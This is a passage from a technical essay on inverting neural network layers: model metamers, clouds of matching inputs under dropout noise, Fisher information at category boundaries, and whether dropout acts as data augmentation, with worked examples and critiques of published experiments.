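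Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties to AlexNet's metamers made them easier to recognise, though they remained much harder to recognise than photographs. The penalties also made the activities harder to match. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first ReLU layer passed the tests. Feather and colleagues argue that penalties defeat the purpose of the comparison, because they make the images look natural whether or not the network requires it.

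### A fact about the layer or about the search

Model metamers make non-uniqueness a finding in itself. If a photograph of a dog and a noise-like image produce the same activity in a layer, that layer does not distinguish between them, and no later layer can recover the difference. One closely matched pair is enough to show this, regardless of how the search found it. A search with a prior that returned only pictures of dogs would not have revealed it.

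One objection is that a metamer may mainly reflect the path the search took. If a linear layer maps 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 units, gradient descent from random noise would leave at least 149,528 dimensions of that noise unchanged. The result would therefore look noisy, even if most of the matching images near natural photographs looked normal. Real networks are not linear, but the starting image still influences the result. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search is not guaranteed to sample metamers evenly, and that this could exaggerate or reduce the differences between networks.

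Their other results show that the starting point cannot be the whole explanation. The same procedure gave much more recognisable metamers for networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to mislead it. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers from standard vision networks, and tended to fail on the same ones as people. Feather and colleagues conclude that some of the differences each network ignores are specific to that network.

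If so, matching several networks at once should help, because only inputs that fit all of them remain. For example, if the original is (1, 0), every input on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 fits a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Adding a second network that computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) leaves only (1, 0).

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this by switching between networks every ten steps. Late-layer metamers from single networks remained unrecognisable, but those from groups of convolutional networks were often recognisable. On average, about 42% of the late-layer metamers kept their label when other networks classified them, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of standard transformers did not show the same improvement. The percentages measure recognition by other networks rather than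 by people, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

The method has since spread beyond images and sound, for instance to graph neural networks in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Which matching input it finds still depends on the search.

Finding small changes that the layer doesn't respond to requires no search. They lie in the directions that the Jacobian J at the original input maps to zero. Behrmann and colleagues did this calculation for small classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. In one of them, the sixth layer responded to far fewer directions than the layers before it, because it reduced the resolution and its ReLUs set some units to zero. The calculation doesn't depend on a starting point or a prior, but it is exact only while the same units stay active. Finding a noise-like image far from the photograph still takes a search.

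## Reading a layer's geometry from the spread of the estimates

A matching input describes the effect of a single noisy run. To learn about the layer itself, one can run the network on the same input x many times with the noise on and invert each noisy activity. The matching inputs form a cloud around x. A tight cloud means that the noise has the same effect as a tiny change to the input, so the layer responds strongly to small changes near x compared with the size of its noise, while a wide cloud means that even fairly large changes can be lost in the noise. Repeating this for many inputs shows how finely the layer distinguishes inputs in different parts of the input space.

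### From noise to a cloud of inputs

For small noise, one can predict the cloud without running any searches. If the noise on one run is ε = r − f(x) and J is the Jacobian at x, the earlier approximation gives the shift of the matching input:

x̂ − x ≈ (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀε

If the noise has mean zero, the cloud is centred on x. Averaging (x̂ − x)(x̂ − x)ᵀ over many draws of the noise gives its covariance matrix, which describes the width of the cloud in every direction:

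Cov(x̂) ≈ (JᵀJ)⁻¹JᵀΣJ(JᵀJ)⁻¹

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If every unit has independent noise of variance s², the formula reduces to s²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. For a network with a single input value, this is s² divided by the sum of the squared slopes of the units.

A single unit, f(x) = sigmoid(4x), has slope 4f(x)(1 − f(x)), which is 1 at x = 0 and about 0.071 at x = 1. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is added to the unit's activity at every input, the estimates of x have a standard deviation of 0.001 at x = 0 and about 0.014 at x = 1. The estimates spread more at x = 1 because the unit is nearly saturated there, so the input has to move about 14 times as far to produce the same change in activity.

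The approximation fails quickly as the noise grows. With a standard deviation of 0.01 at x = 1, an activity one standard deviation too high matches an input of 1.21, and one equally far too low matches 0.89, so the estimates spread further above 1 than below it. In about 3.6% of runs, the noisy activity exceeds 1, which no input can produce. The search then moves towards infinity, and the measured variance depends largely on when it stops.

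With two inputs, the cloud of estimates is roughly an ellipse. For example, the layer f(x₁, x₂) = (ReLU(3x₁), ReLU(x₂)) responds three times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂, so equal noise on the two units gives an ellipse three times as long in the x₂ direction. A layer is usually sensitive to input changes in the directions where the cloud is narrow.

The exception is a direction that the layer ignores completely. In the earlier layer ReLU(x₁ + x₂), gradient descent never changes the difference between the two inputs, so if every search starts at the original input, the cloud has no width in that direction. On a plot, it would look like the direction the layer distinguishes best. Searches from random starts would give it a large width, but that width would come entirely from the starts. The formula can't be used here because JᵀJ has no inverse, so it is sensible to check J for such directions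 before interpreting any ellipse.

### Fisher information and the smallest possible spread

The size of the cloud depends on the search as well as on the layer and its noise. Fisher information depends only on the layer and its noise. Let P(r | x) be the probability density of the noisy activity r when the input is x. For a single input value, the Fisher information is

F(x) = the average over r of (∂ log P(r | x) / ∂x)²

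If a small change in x hardly alters the distribution of noisy activities, the derivative is close to zero for most r, so F(x) is small. By the Cramér–Rao bound, any method that estimates x from r alone and is correct on average has a variance of at least 1/F(x).

If every unit has independent Gaussian noise of variance s², F is the sum of the squared slopes divided by s². The variance in the covariance formula is then exactly 1/F, so for small noise no unbiased method can have lower variance than minimising squared error. In this case, the inverse of the cloud's variance directly measures Fisher information.

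Fisher information also determines how well an ideal observer could tell which of two nearby inputs produced a noisy activity. Psychologists measure this with d′, the distance between two signals in units of the noise. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use d′ = |δx|√F(x) for inputs that differ by δx. For the sigmoid unit with noise of 0.001, two inputs 0.01 apart have a d′ of 10 near x = 0, so the observer would almost never confuse them. Near x = 1, their d′ is about 0.7, and the observer would identify the right one only about 64% of the time.

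With several inputs, F becomes a matrix, equal to JᵀΣ⁻¹J for Gaussian noise whose covariance Σ does not change with the input. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) point out in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, the sequel to their 2021 work, that there is no Cramér–Rao bound along directions that the layer ignores, where F is zero. An image has many such directions, so the width of a cloud of images can be meaningful only in the others.

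### Why the spread should shrink at a category boundary

*Categorical perception* is the tendency to notice a difference more easily when it crosses the line between two categories. In a 1957 experiment, American listeners distinguished a /ba/ from a /da/ better than they distinguished two versions of /ba/, even when the physical difference was the same. *Neural Network Models of Categorical Perception* (Damper and Harnad, 2000) traces neural-network models of the effect back to 1977 and reports that several different neural mechanisms can produce it.

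Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal argue that a network should develop the same property whenever it learns to classify despite noise. Their argument starts from cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is large when the network gives the correct category a low probability. Apart from a constant, the average loss is the sum of two costs. One comes from an output stage that makes poor use of the hidden activity. The other is the information about the category that is lost between the input and the noisy hidden activity. If the layer has many more units than there are relevant input values, noise accounts for a loss of about

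½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

where p(x) is how often each input occurs. F_code is the Fisher information of the noisy activity, as defined above. F_cat measures instead how quickly the probabilities of the categories change with the input:

F_cat(x) = the sum over categories y of P′(y | x)² / P(y | x)

The ratio makes sense because noise shifts the input that the activity appears to represent, typically by about 1/√F_code. This shift can change the answer near a category boundary, but it does no harm deep inside a category, where nearby inputs all belong to the same category. A network with limited precision should therefore concentrate it near boundaries, which means making F_code large where F_cat is large.

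How closely F_code should follow F_cat depends on what limits the precision. If the limit is on how much information the layer carries about the input, the two should be proportional at the optimum. If the limit is on the average of F_code, then F_code should be proportional to the square root of F_cat, so a 14-fold difference in F_cat becomes less than a 4-fold difference in F_code. The theory therefore predicts where a layer should be most sensitive much more definitely than it predicts how large the differences in sensitivity should be.

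The predicted location is not always the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found in 2025 that F_cat generally has its maximum near the boundary but not on it. For two categories,

F_cat(x) = P(+ | x) · P(− | x) · L′(x)²

where L is the logarithm of the odds between them. The product of the probabilities is largest at the boundary, where both are ½. But if the odds change faster on one side, the maximum of the whole expression moves to that side. For two normal distributions with different widths, it moves towards the wider category.

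The size of the shift varies a lot. For two equally common categories centred at −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the paper's formulas give a boundary at about −0.09 and a maximum at about 0.01. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the maximum at 0.81. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe the shift as typically small, which is true for well-separated categories like the first pair. For pairs like the second, a peak some way from the boundary would support the theory, and a peak exactly on the boundary would be slight evidence against the theory.

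### The clouds measured in 2021

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal measured clouds of matching inputs in two small classification problems. In both, the two categories had the same width, so the theory predicts a peak exactly at the boundary.

The first problem had a one-dimensional input and two categories, which were normal distributions centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a variance of 0.25. The probability that an input x belongs to the right-hand category is sigmoid(4x), the same function as in the one-unit example. F_cat is 4 at the boundary, x = 0, and about 0.28 at x = 1.

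The network had 128 sigmoid units, with Gaussian dropout of standard deviation 1. For each input in a series, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal drew 10,000 noisy activities, inverted each one by gradient descent, and calculated the variance of the resulting estimates. The inverse of the variance peaked at the boundary, as predicted. They then switched the noise off and calculated the distance between the activities for neighbouring inputs, which also peaked at the boundary. Calculating this distance involves no inversion, so gradient descent alone is unlikely to explain the peak.

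The second problem had two input values and categories centred at (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The boundary is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 0. F_cat is now a matrix, and on the boundary its value is 8 across the line and 0 along it. The theory therefore predicts ellipses that are narrow across the boundary and long in the direction parallel to it.

This network used ReLU units and ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.2. After 1, 4 and 20 epochs (passes through the training data), Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal inverted 100 noisy activities for each input in a 5 × 5 grid and drew an ellipse at two standard deviations around each cloud of estimates. As training went on, the ellipses narrowed across the boundary but stayed long in the direction that did not risk crossing it.

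The comparison over training is the most useful part of this experiment. Even if the underlying distribution were round, chance would typically make an ellipse drawn from 100 points about 13% longer than it is wide, but it would not line up the ellipses with the boundary or make them line up better as the network learned. The positions of the grid points alone can't explain this change either, because they stayed the same throughout training.

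### Where the spread and the Fisher information disagree

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) use the Cramér–Rao bound to relate the clouds of estimates to F_code. The bound is only a lower limit on a cloud's variance, which can be far higher. Under multiplicative noise, the variance usually exceeds the bound because squared error gives too much weight to the noisiest units.

The two-unit network f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(2x)) shows a mild case. At x = 1, Gaussian dropout gives the units noise variances of σ² and 4σ². By the covariance formula, the matching inputs have a variance of

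(1² · σ² + 2² · 4σ²) / (1² + 2²)² = 0.68σ²

With the weighted squared error from earlier, the variance is only 0.5σ². The excess can vary greatly from one input to another, so it can move the peaks of a map, which a constant excess would not do.

To see how much, consider a layer of two sigmoid units that report the probabilities of the two categories in the first 2021 problem:

f(x) = (sigmoid(4x), sigmoid(−4x))

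The table compares the spread of the matching inputs with the smallest spread the Cramér–Rao bound allows. All values are standard deviations for weak noise, in multiples of the noise scale σ.

| Noise at each unit | Squared error, x = 0 | Squared error, x = 1 | Smallest possible, x = 0 | Smallest possible, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere | 0.71 | 10.0 | 0.71 | 10.0 |
| Variance proportional to activity | 0.50 | 7.1 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
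| Standard deviation proportional to activity (Gaussian dropout) | 0.35 | 7.0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In the squared-error columns, the spread is at least 14 times as large at x = 1 as at the boundary for all three kinds of noise. But under Gaussian dropout, the smallest possible spread is lower at x = 1 than at the boundary, so Fisher information is higher inside the category, the opposite of what the clouds suggest.

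This happens because the second unit's activity is only 0.018 at x = 1. Multiplicative noise barely changes a number that small, so anyone who knew how the noise worked could estimate x accurately from this unit. Squared error weights the two units equally, even though the first unit's noise is about 55 times as large. When the noise is stronger, its size also carries some information about x, but for Gaussian dropout this multiplies Fisher information by the same factor, 1 + 2σ², at every input, so the comparison does not change.

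The first 2021 experiment may have the same problem, because it combined sigmoid units, Gaussian dropout and squared error. That depends on how close to zero the 128 units get inside each category, which can't be determined from the variance curve. The curve shows that dropout moves the matching inputs least at the boundary, but F_code could still have its maximum elsewhere.

One can still defend squared error as a description of what the network can use. The next layer takes weighted sums with fixed weights, and an activity of 0.018 adds little to a sum unless its weight is very large. An ideal observer that divides every activity by its expected noise may therefore be a poor model of that layer. On this view, the spread is worth measuring, and the only mistake is calling the inverse of the spread Fisher information.

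The ordinary dropout used in the second experiment does not satisfy the conditions for the bound, because the theory in the 2025 article assumes probability densities smooth enough for Fisher information to be finite. Under dropout, the surviving units keep their exact noise-free activities, so two active ones with independent weights are enough to recover a two-dimensional input. The smallest possible spread is therefore zero for almost every draw from a wide layer. The ellipses have a visible width only because minimizing squared error also means fitting the zeros of the dropped units.

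The Cramér–Rao argument fails here, but the ellipses can still be interpreted using the covariance formula, which doesn't need a smooth density. At a dropout rate of 0.2, unit i has a noise variance of 0.25fᵢ(x)². Putting these variances into Σ predicts the ellipse for any grid point, as long as the noise is small. Ellipses that are narrow across the boundary therefore mean that the layer's activity changes quickly in that direction relative to the dropout noise.

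### What bias and early stopping do to the cloud

The bound in its simple form also assumes that the estimates are correct on average. If b(x) is the average error at x, the bound becomes

Var(x̂) ≥ (1 + b′(x))² / F(x)

A method that halved every estimate, for example, would cut the variance to a quarter without any change in the layer. Penalties for unnatural images can also reduce the variance this way, usually more where the layer responds weakly, because the activity constrains the estimate less there. Saturated units and ReLU thresholds cause bias even without a penalty.

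Starting each search at the original input x creates a different problem, because the Cramér–Rao bound applies to methods that use only r, and such a search also uses x. With zero steps, it would return x every time, and the cloud would have no spread. If there is only one minimum and the search converges to it, the result doesn't depend on the starting point, so the problem affects only searches that stop early or could end at different minima.

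Early stopping affects some inputs much more than others. For the unit f(x) = sigmoid(4x) with a step size of 0.1, each step near x = 0 removes 20% of the remaining distance to the matching input. Near x = 1 it removes only 0.1%. If every search starts at the original input, the measured spread at x = 1, compared with that at x = 0, is:

| Steps | Share of the distance covered at x = 1 | Spread at x = 1 relative to x = 0 |
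|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.9 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 14.1 |

After 100 steps, the 14-fold difference has almost disappeared. The error at x = 1 is hardly changing by then, so a rule that stops the search when progress is slow would also end it there.

If the searches in the 2021 experiments started from the original input and stopped early, flat regions would look more sensitive than they are, and the real contrast between the boundary and the interior would be larger than the measured one. Unfinished searches from random starts would exaggerate the contrast, because part of the starting spread would remain in the estimates, mostly in the flat regions. The article gives neither a starting point nor a stopping rule, so anyone repeating the experiment should look for both in the published code, then run a sample of the searches for ten times as long and see whether the variances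 change.

Another good test is to compare the cloud with the covariance formula, since automatic differentiation can calculate J exactly for a small network. The two should agree when the noise is weak. If they disagree, reducing the noise tenfold should make them agree, and a remaining gap suggests a problem with the search. With Gaussian dropout of standard deviation 1, some disagreement is likely even if every search succeeds, because the formula treats the layer as linear.

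### Larger networks, without inversion

For larger networks, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal replaced clouds of matching inputs with sequences of images that change gradually from one category into another. They measured the cosine distance between the noise-free activities of neighbouring images. A large distance means that the layer's activity changes quickly at that point in the sequence.

In one sequence, a handwritten 4 turned into a 9. Before training, the distances in a network with two hidden layers of 256 units were roughly the same throughout the sequence. After training, they peaked clearly where the network's answer changed. To check that the peak was not specific to this pair of digits, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made sequences for 4,500 pairs and kept the 1,650 that passed directly from one category to the other, with a boundary not too close to either end. On average, the distances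 peaked in all three hidden layers of another network, and the peak was stronger in deeper layers.

The results for photographs were less uniform. In a convolutional network trained to tell cats from dogs, the last hidden layer distinguished neighbouring images almost only when they were on opposite sides of the category boundary. The first convolutional layers showed no peak at the boundary and mostly followed pixel differences. In one sequence, their largest response came when the animal's tongue appeared. So expansion at category boundaries is a property of the later layers of a trained network, and we should not expect to see it in a cloud measured in an early layer.

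Cosine distance does not account for the noise, so these results could not show whether Fisher information has the same peak. In *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2023) therefore calculated F_code directly. This is practical if the noise is independent across units, because the layer's Fisher information is then the sum of each unit's contribution. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 sigmoid units on three overlapping categories in two dimensions. Between categories, the layer was most sensitive in the direction across the boundary, and its sensitivity in that direction was greatest at the boundary.

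The 2025 article repeats the calculation with two hidden layers and compares F_code with F_cat across the whole plane. After training, F_code and F_cat had similar patterns. Sensitivity along the boundaries shrank during training relative to sensitivity across them, except where all three categories overlap and a second direction helps tell them apart. On a sequence from 4 to 9, the Fisher information of the last hidden layer peaked at the boundary, and its curve was almost the same as that of the cosine distance, apart from scale.

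These calculations are much better evidence for the theory than the clouds, but they used noise that favours it. The noise variance at each unit was proportional to the unit's activity, as in the second row of the table above. If each unit's activity is the probability of a category, weak noise of this kind makes F_code exactly proportional to F_cat, whatever the categories are. The hidden units in these networks did not have to represent these probabilities, so the agreement was not automatic. But the same layer could give a different curve under Gaussian dropout, and repeating the calculation with that noise would settle how to interpret the 2021 clouds.

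Noise in earlier layers is another problem that the 2025 article leaves for future work. It produces correlated noise in the layers above, so a layer's Fisher information is no longer a sum over units. The covariance formula allows for these correlations through Σ, which one can estimate from repeated noisy runs. For weak noise, the spread of the matching inputs is therefore easier to predict than Fisher information in networks with dropout on every layer.

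There is some evidence of similar geometry outside image classifiers. Cacioli (2026) examined how six language models represent Arabic numerals and found that the distances between their hidden activities fitted a model that adds extra distance at category boundaries.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also use the geometry to explain why dropout helps training. Dropout can be treated as a way of generating extra training examples, and the clouds show that these examples are varied inside a category but restricted in the direction where they might cross into another one. Noise added to the input has the same size everywhere, so it may be too weak inside a category and too strong near a boundary. The theory implies that deeper layers should tolerate more dropout because they separate the categories more strongly.

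They tested this last point on CIFAR-10 with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, varying the dropout rate from 0 to 0.7 at the input or one of the hidden layers while keeping the other two rates at 0.2. The best rate rose with depth. A rate of 0.7 badly reduced accuracy at the input but did little damage in the last hidden layer. This fits the theory, but a simpler explanation is that a deleted pixel is lost to the whole network, while 1,024 hidden units that have to separate only ten categories probably contain many near-duplicates, so dropping most of them removes little information.

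## Replacing dropout with inputs found by inversion

Bouthillier and colleagues proposed that dropout generates extra training examples, and they developed the search for matching inputs to test this idea. Researchers already had two common explanations for why dropout improves accuracy. One is that every mask defines a slightly different network, so dropout trains a huge number of networks with shared weights, and the final network approximates their average. The other is that dropout prevents *co-adaptation*, where a hidden unit is useful only in combination with particular other units. Because dropout often removes those other units, the unit has to be useful without them.

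Bouthillier and colleagues proposed that dropout is a form of data augmentation. Augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples, such as shifted or rotated photographs, that keep their original labels. Someone normally has to choose the alterations, and those that work for photographs may be useless for sound. With dropout, no one would have to choose them, because the network's own features would determine how each input changes.

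If this explains the benefit of dropout, a network trained on the matching inputs, without noise in its hidden layers, should do as well as one trained with dropout.

### The training experiment

Bouthillier and colleagues alternated epochs of training on the original inputs x with epochs of training on matching inputs x̂, one for each original. They generated the matching inputs with the weights from the start of the epoch, so the match became less exact as the weights changed.

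Each search used 20 steps to find one input that fit both hidden layers, with a step size of 300 for the first layer and 30 for the second. With the summed squared error used so far, a step size of 300 would converge only if the layer's strongest response to a change in the input was below about 0.06. The error was therefore probably an average over many units or examples, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to find a suitable step size again.

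The method is far too slow to replace dropout in practice. Training for one epoch of each kind takes about 22 forward and backward passes per image, 20 of them for the search, while two epochs of dropout take only two.

The networks had two hidden layers of ReLU units, with sizes of 2,500 and 2,500; 2,500 and 1,250; 1,500 and 1,500; or 1,500 and 750. For MNIST, Bouthillier and colleagues trained on 50,000 digits for 501 epochs and used another 10,000 to choose the best version of each network. They then trained that version on all 60,000 for 150 more epochs and averaged the error over the last 75. They used the same procedure for the compressed CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks had no information about which pixels were neighbours, which made the task much harder than it would be for a convolutional network.

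Bouthillier and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy compared with dropout, and slightly better results on CIFAR-10. They present the error rates in plots, without a table.

On MNIST, "no significant loss" doesn't rule out a meaningful difference. Networks of this kind misclassify about 1% of the 10,000 test digits, or 100 digits, and chance alone would typically change that number by about 10. A method that made 10% more mistakes than dropout could therefore easily look equivalent in a single comparison.

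### What the altered images look like

To visualise the matching inputs, Bouthillier and colleagues used autoencoders instead of the classifiers, because features learned without labels are more general and give more attractive images. They trained each autoencoder for 300 epochs with a dropout rate of 0.4 on the hidden layer, then inverted its noisy activities. The resulting digits and photographs looked almost natural, and their classes were still recognisable. This is encouraging, but the matching inputs in the training experiment may have looked less natural, because they came from different networks, some of them barely trained.

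The earlier experiment that switched off a digit's most active features one at a time gives a better idea of what the search does. A two-pixel example shows how least squares makes the search break up a stroke instead of erasing it.

Suppose a stroke covers two pixels, each with value 1. One unit detects the whole stroke and computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), while another computes ReLU(x₁). Their activity is (2, 1), and switching off the first unit gives the target (0, 1).

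| Change to the image | Pixels | Activity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 |
| Erase the stroke | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Erase the second pixel | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Make the second pixel negative | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Gradient descent from the original input converges to the input in the last row. The second pixel changes to cancel the first unit's response, while the first pixel stays the same because the other unit's response depends on it.

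The small-noise formula gives the same result in general. If the dropped unit k has activity aₖ and jₖ is its row of the Jacobian, written as a column, then

x̂ − x ≈ −aₖ (JᵀJ)⁻¹jₖ

Erasing the feature would change the image along jₖ, which is (1, 1) in the example. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ turns this into (0, 1), so the search changes only the pixel that the other unit doesn't use. In a real layer, hundreds of units overlap, and the change that sets one of them to zero without affecting the rest can be an intricate pattern.

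### Varying the amount of dropout

If dropout is a form of data augmentation, its alterations may vary too little in size. In a layer of 2,500 units with a dropout rate of 0.5, about 95% of masks drop between 48% and 52% of the units. The masks drop different units but disturb the activity by a similar amount. Bouthillier and colleagues compare this to shifting every training image by the same large distance, when a mixture of small and large shifts would be better.

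Their alternative, *random dropout*, first draws a rate ρ between 0 and a maximum p, with every value equally likely, and then uses that rate for the whole layer:

r = f(x) ∗ m / (1 − ρ)

Here m is the mask of zeros and ones. The rate is drawn anew for each example and layer. All units in a layer must share the rate, because if each unit had its own, every unit would drop out with probability p/2 and the total would again be nearly constant.

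The size of the disturbance now varies a lot with ρ. Its expected squared length is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the squared length of the activity, so the ratio is 11% at ρ = 0.1 and 100% at ρ = 0.5. Some matching inputs are therefore close to the original and others are far from it.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared the two schemes on networks with 2,500 units in the first hidden layer and 625, 1,250 or 2,500 in the second. With fixed rates, they varied the input rate from 0 to 0.7 while keeping the hidden rate at 0.5, then varied the hidden rate over the same range while keeping the input rate at 0.2. With random dropout, they used the same maximum rate for all layers and varied it from 0 to 0.8.

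Random dropout did slightly better, with no noticeable extra computation. The machine-learning researcher Hugo Larochelle, who summarised the first version of the paper, agreed that it can help, "though not by much". Lower average noise probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a maximum rate of 0.4 gives an average of 0.2, and the fixed settings included 0.2 at every layer.

The improvement only weakly supports the augmentation view, because other views predict it too. For example, if dropout is seen as averaging many networks, random rates could help by adding networks of different sizes to the average. *Jumpout*, a later method, also varies the rate but makes small rates the most common. Its rationale is that the linear function the network computes on each region of inputs should be trained mostly on examples from nearby regions.

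The first version of the paper also used the augmentation view to explain why dropout leaves fewer hidden units active. As Larochelle describes it, the matching inputs might form new, isolated clusters of each class, and separating more clusters might require sparser activity. Bouthillier and colleagues tested whether more clusters lead to sparser activity by dividing a circle into short arcs and assigning them to ten classes in rotation. Networks trained on more arcs developed sparser activity. They did not test whether matching inputs form such clusters, and the final version of the paper omits the argument.

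### Equal accuracy without an equal mechanism

Two training methods can give the same accuracy for different reasons. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) matched dropout's performance on language models without altering the inputs. They replaced dropout with a penalty on how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in its hidden activities, and added specially designed noise to the weight updates. Applied to this result, the reasoning of the 2015 experiment would imply that dropout is a penalty.

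The two descriptions may be compatible, since training on slightly noisy inputs acts much like a penalty. But Wei and colleagues also found that predictions on held-out text got worse as they averaged the loss over more dropout masks before each update. This averaging leaves the expected loss unchanged but makes the updates less random. The result is harder to fit into the augmentation view, because if dropout helped only by covering more of the input space, using more masks per update should do no harm. With four masks, adding the missing randomness back to the updates restored the performance of ordinary dropout.

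So part of dropout's benefit, at least in these models, comes from random updates. Training on one matching input per example also makes the updates random, so the 2015 experiment cannot separate the effect of random updates from the effect of more varied examples. Averaging the updates over several matching inputs per image would test this directly.

The updates also differ between the two methods, as Bouthillier and colleagues pointed out. Take the two-unit network f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(2x)) again, with x = 1 and the second unit dropped without rescaling. Add an output unit that computes v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ from the hidden activities h₁ and h₂. Each column of the table omits a common factor, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

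| | Dropout | Training on x̂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Gradient for v₁ and v₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Gradient for the first unit's input weight | v₁ | 0.2v₁ |
| Gradient for the second unit's input weight | 0 | 0.2v₂ |

Dropout leaves v₂ unchanged, while training on the matching input changes v₂ twice as much as v₁.

A better match would bring the two methods closer. If x̂ reproduced the noisy activity exactly, all the weights above the layer would receive the same updates under both methods. The dropped unit's incoming weights would receive none, because a ReLU unit below its threshold passes no error back. The updates to the remaining units' incoming weights would differ only in using x̂ in place of x and, with rescaling, by a factor of 1/(1 − p). The claim of equivalence therefore depends heavily on the size of the residuals, which Bouthillier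 and colleagues do not report.

Their conclusion about co-adaptation is the least secure part of the paper. They argue that preventing it cannot be a key property of dropout, because a network without hidden noise did just as well. But they did not measure co-adaptation in either network. The search for a matching input also reduces the dropped units' activity as far as it can, so the layer above still has to work without them. Training on such inputs could therefore discourage co-adaptation much as dropout does.

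According to Larochelle, the comparison network still used ordinary dropout on its input layer, at least in the first version of the paper, so it wasn't entirely free of noise. But this input noise alone doesn't explain the result, because the experiment showed that the network also needed the matching inputs to perform as well as full dropout.

### Where an altered input keeps its label

Augmentation helps only if the altered examples still fit their labels. A matching input is given the same label as the original, but nothing in the search prevents a 4 from turning into something closer to a 9.

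This may rarely happen in a trained network, because in the ellipses that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal measured, the matching inputs varied least in the direction that could take them across a boundary.

This protection is weaker early in training. The layer has not yet separated the categories, so noise is more likely to carry a matching input across a boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal therefore expect dropout to work better if its rate rises during training. They cite 2017 experiments by Morerio and colleagues, in which a rising rate worked better than a fixed or falling one on several image datasets. They also expect dropout to do harm when there are too few examples to learn the categories, as Srivastava and colleagues had observed.

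The results of the CIFAR-10 experiment on dropout and depth, described earlier, call for some caution. The researchers ran every setting ten times for 1,000 epochs and averaged the ten best test accuracies from each run, because different dropout rates might need different training times. That is reasonable, but choosing the best epochs on the test set inflates every accuracy and favours settings whose accuracy fluctuates more. This is unlikely to explain the severe loss of accuracy with a dropout rate of 0.7 at the input, but it could explain small differences between neighbouring rates.

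To check the labels for Bouthillier and colleagues' networks, one could show the matching inputs to people or to an independent classifier at different stages of training. Larochelle suggested also training a different type of classifier, such as a support vector machine, on these inputs. If that classifier improved, the matching inputs would carry useful information about the data. The benefit would depend more on how the original kind of network learns if only that kind improved. Bouthillier and colleagues also proposed training one network on the matching inputs of another.

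### Evidence from larger networks

No published study appears to have used larger networks to repeat the training on matching inputs, even though Bouthillier and colleagues asked for this. Later work has tested related ideas by applying noise directly to the hidden activities, without searching for inputs.

In *Demystifying Dropout*, Gao, Pei and Huang (2019) separated the two places where dropout acts. *Forward dropout* removes units when the network computes its output but uses the complete activities to calculate the updates. *Backward dropout* does the reverse. They tried six dropout rates between 0.005 and 0.3 on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the best accuracy for each method, averaged over four runs.

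| Network | No dropout | Standard | Forward only | Backward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet-Quick (5 layers) | 75.79% | 76.57% | 76.27% | 75.99% |
| ResNet-20 (20 layers) | 91.43% | 91.93% | 91.71% | 91.47% |

Forward dropout, which Gao and colleagues equate with data augmentation, achieved a little over half of the standard improvement in both networks. They conclude that dropout needs both effects. The improvements are small, however, and forward dropout is a poor substitute for training on matching inputs, which uses the same activities to compute the output and the updates. In the two-unit example, forward dropout would compute the output from (1, 0) but the updates from (1, 2), so the updates would not be the gradient of the loss the network incurred. This mismatch may be why forward dropout reduced ConvNet-Quick's accuracy to 69.08% at a rate of 0.3, where standard dropout reached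 75.23%.

*AutoDropout* (2021) uses the augmentation view to design new kinds of dropout. It searches automatically for good dropout patterns in convolutional networks and transformers, just as earlier methods searched for good ways to alter images.

Whether dropout works as augmentation may also depend on the task. In *Deep Augmentation*, Brüel-Gabrielsson, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied dropout to one layer at a time, mostly in *contrastive learning*. This trains a network, without labels, to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same input and different outputs for different inputs. In the best settings, they also stopped updates from reaching the layers below the dropout. Accuracy rose from 61.64% to 64.01% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, but only from 79.38% to 79.56% on a larger set, ImageNet100. Removing one of the main directions of variation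 from the activities worked about as well as dropout, so the benefit is not specific to dropout.

When training used labels, dropout on single layers didn't help a ResNet on CIFAR-100. It made a transformer worse at judging how similar two sentences are, especially when applied to the higher layers. The transformer result doesn't directly contradict Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, because their theory concerns categories, not similarity scores. The ResNet result is harder to reconcile with their theory, because CIFAR-100 is a classification task and the theory predicts that deeper layers should benefit from noise.

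Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues measured co-adaptation, but define it as two layers carrying nearly the same information. By this measure, it was already weaker in networks trained with labels, which they suggest is why dropout helped those networks less. Their measurements do not show whether individual units depend on one another, so the question Bouthillier and colleagues raised about co-adaptation is still open.

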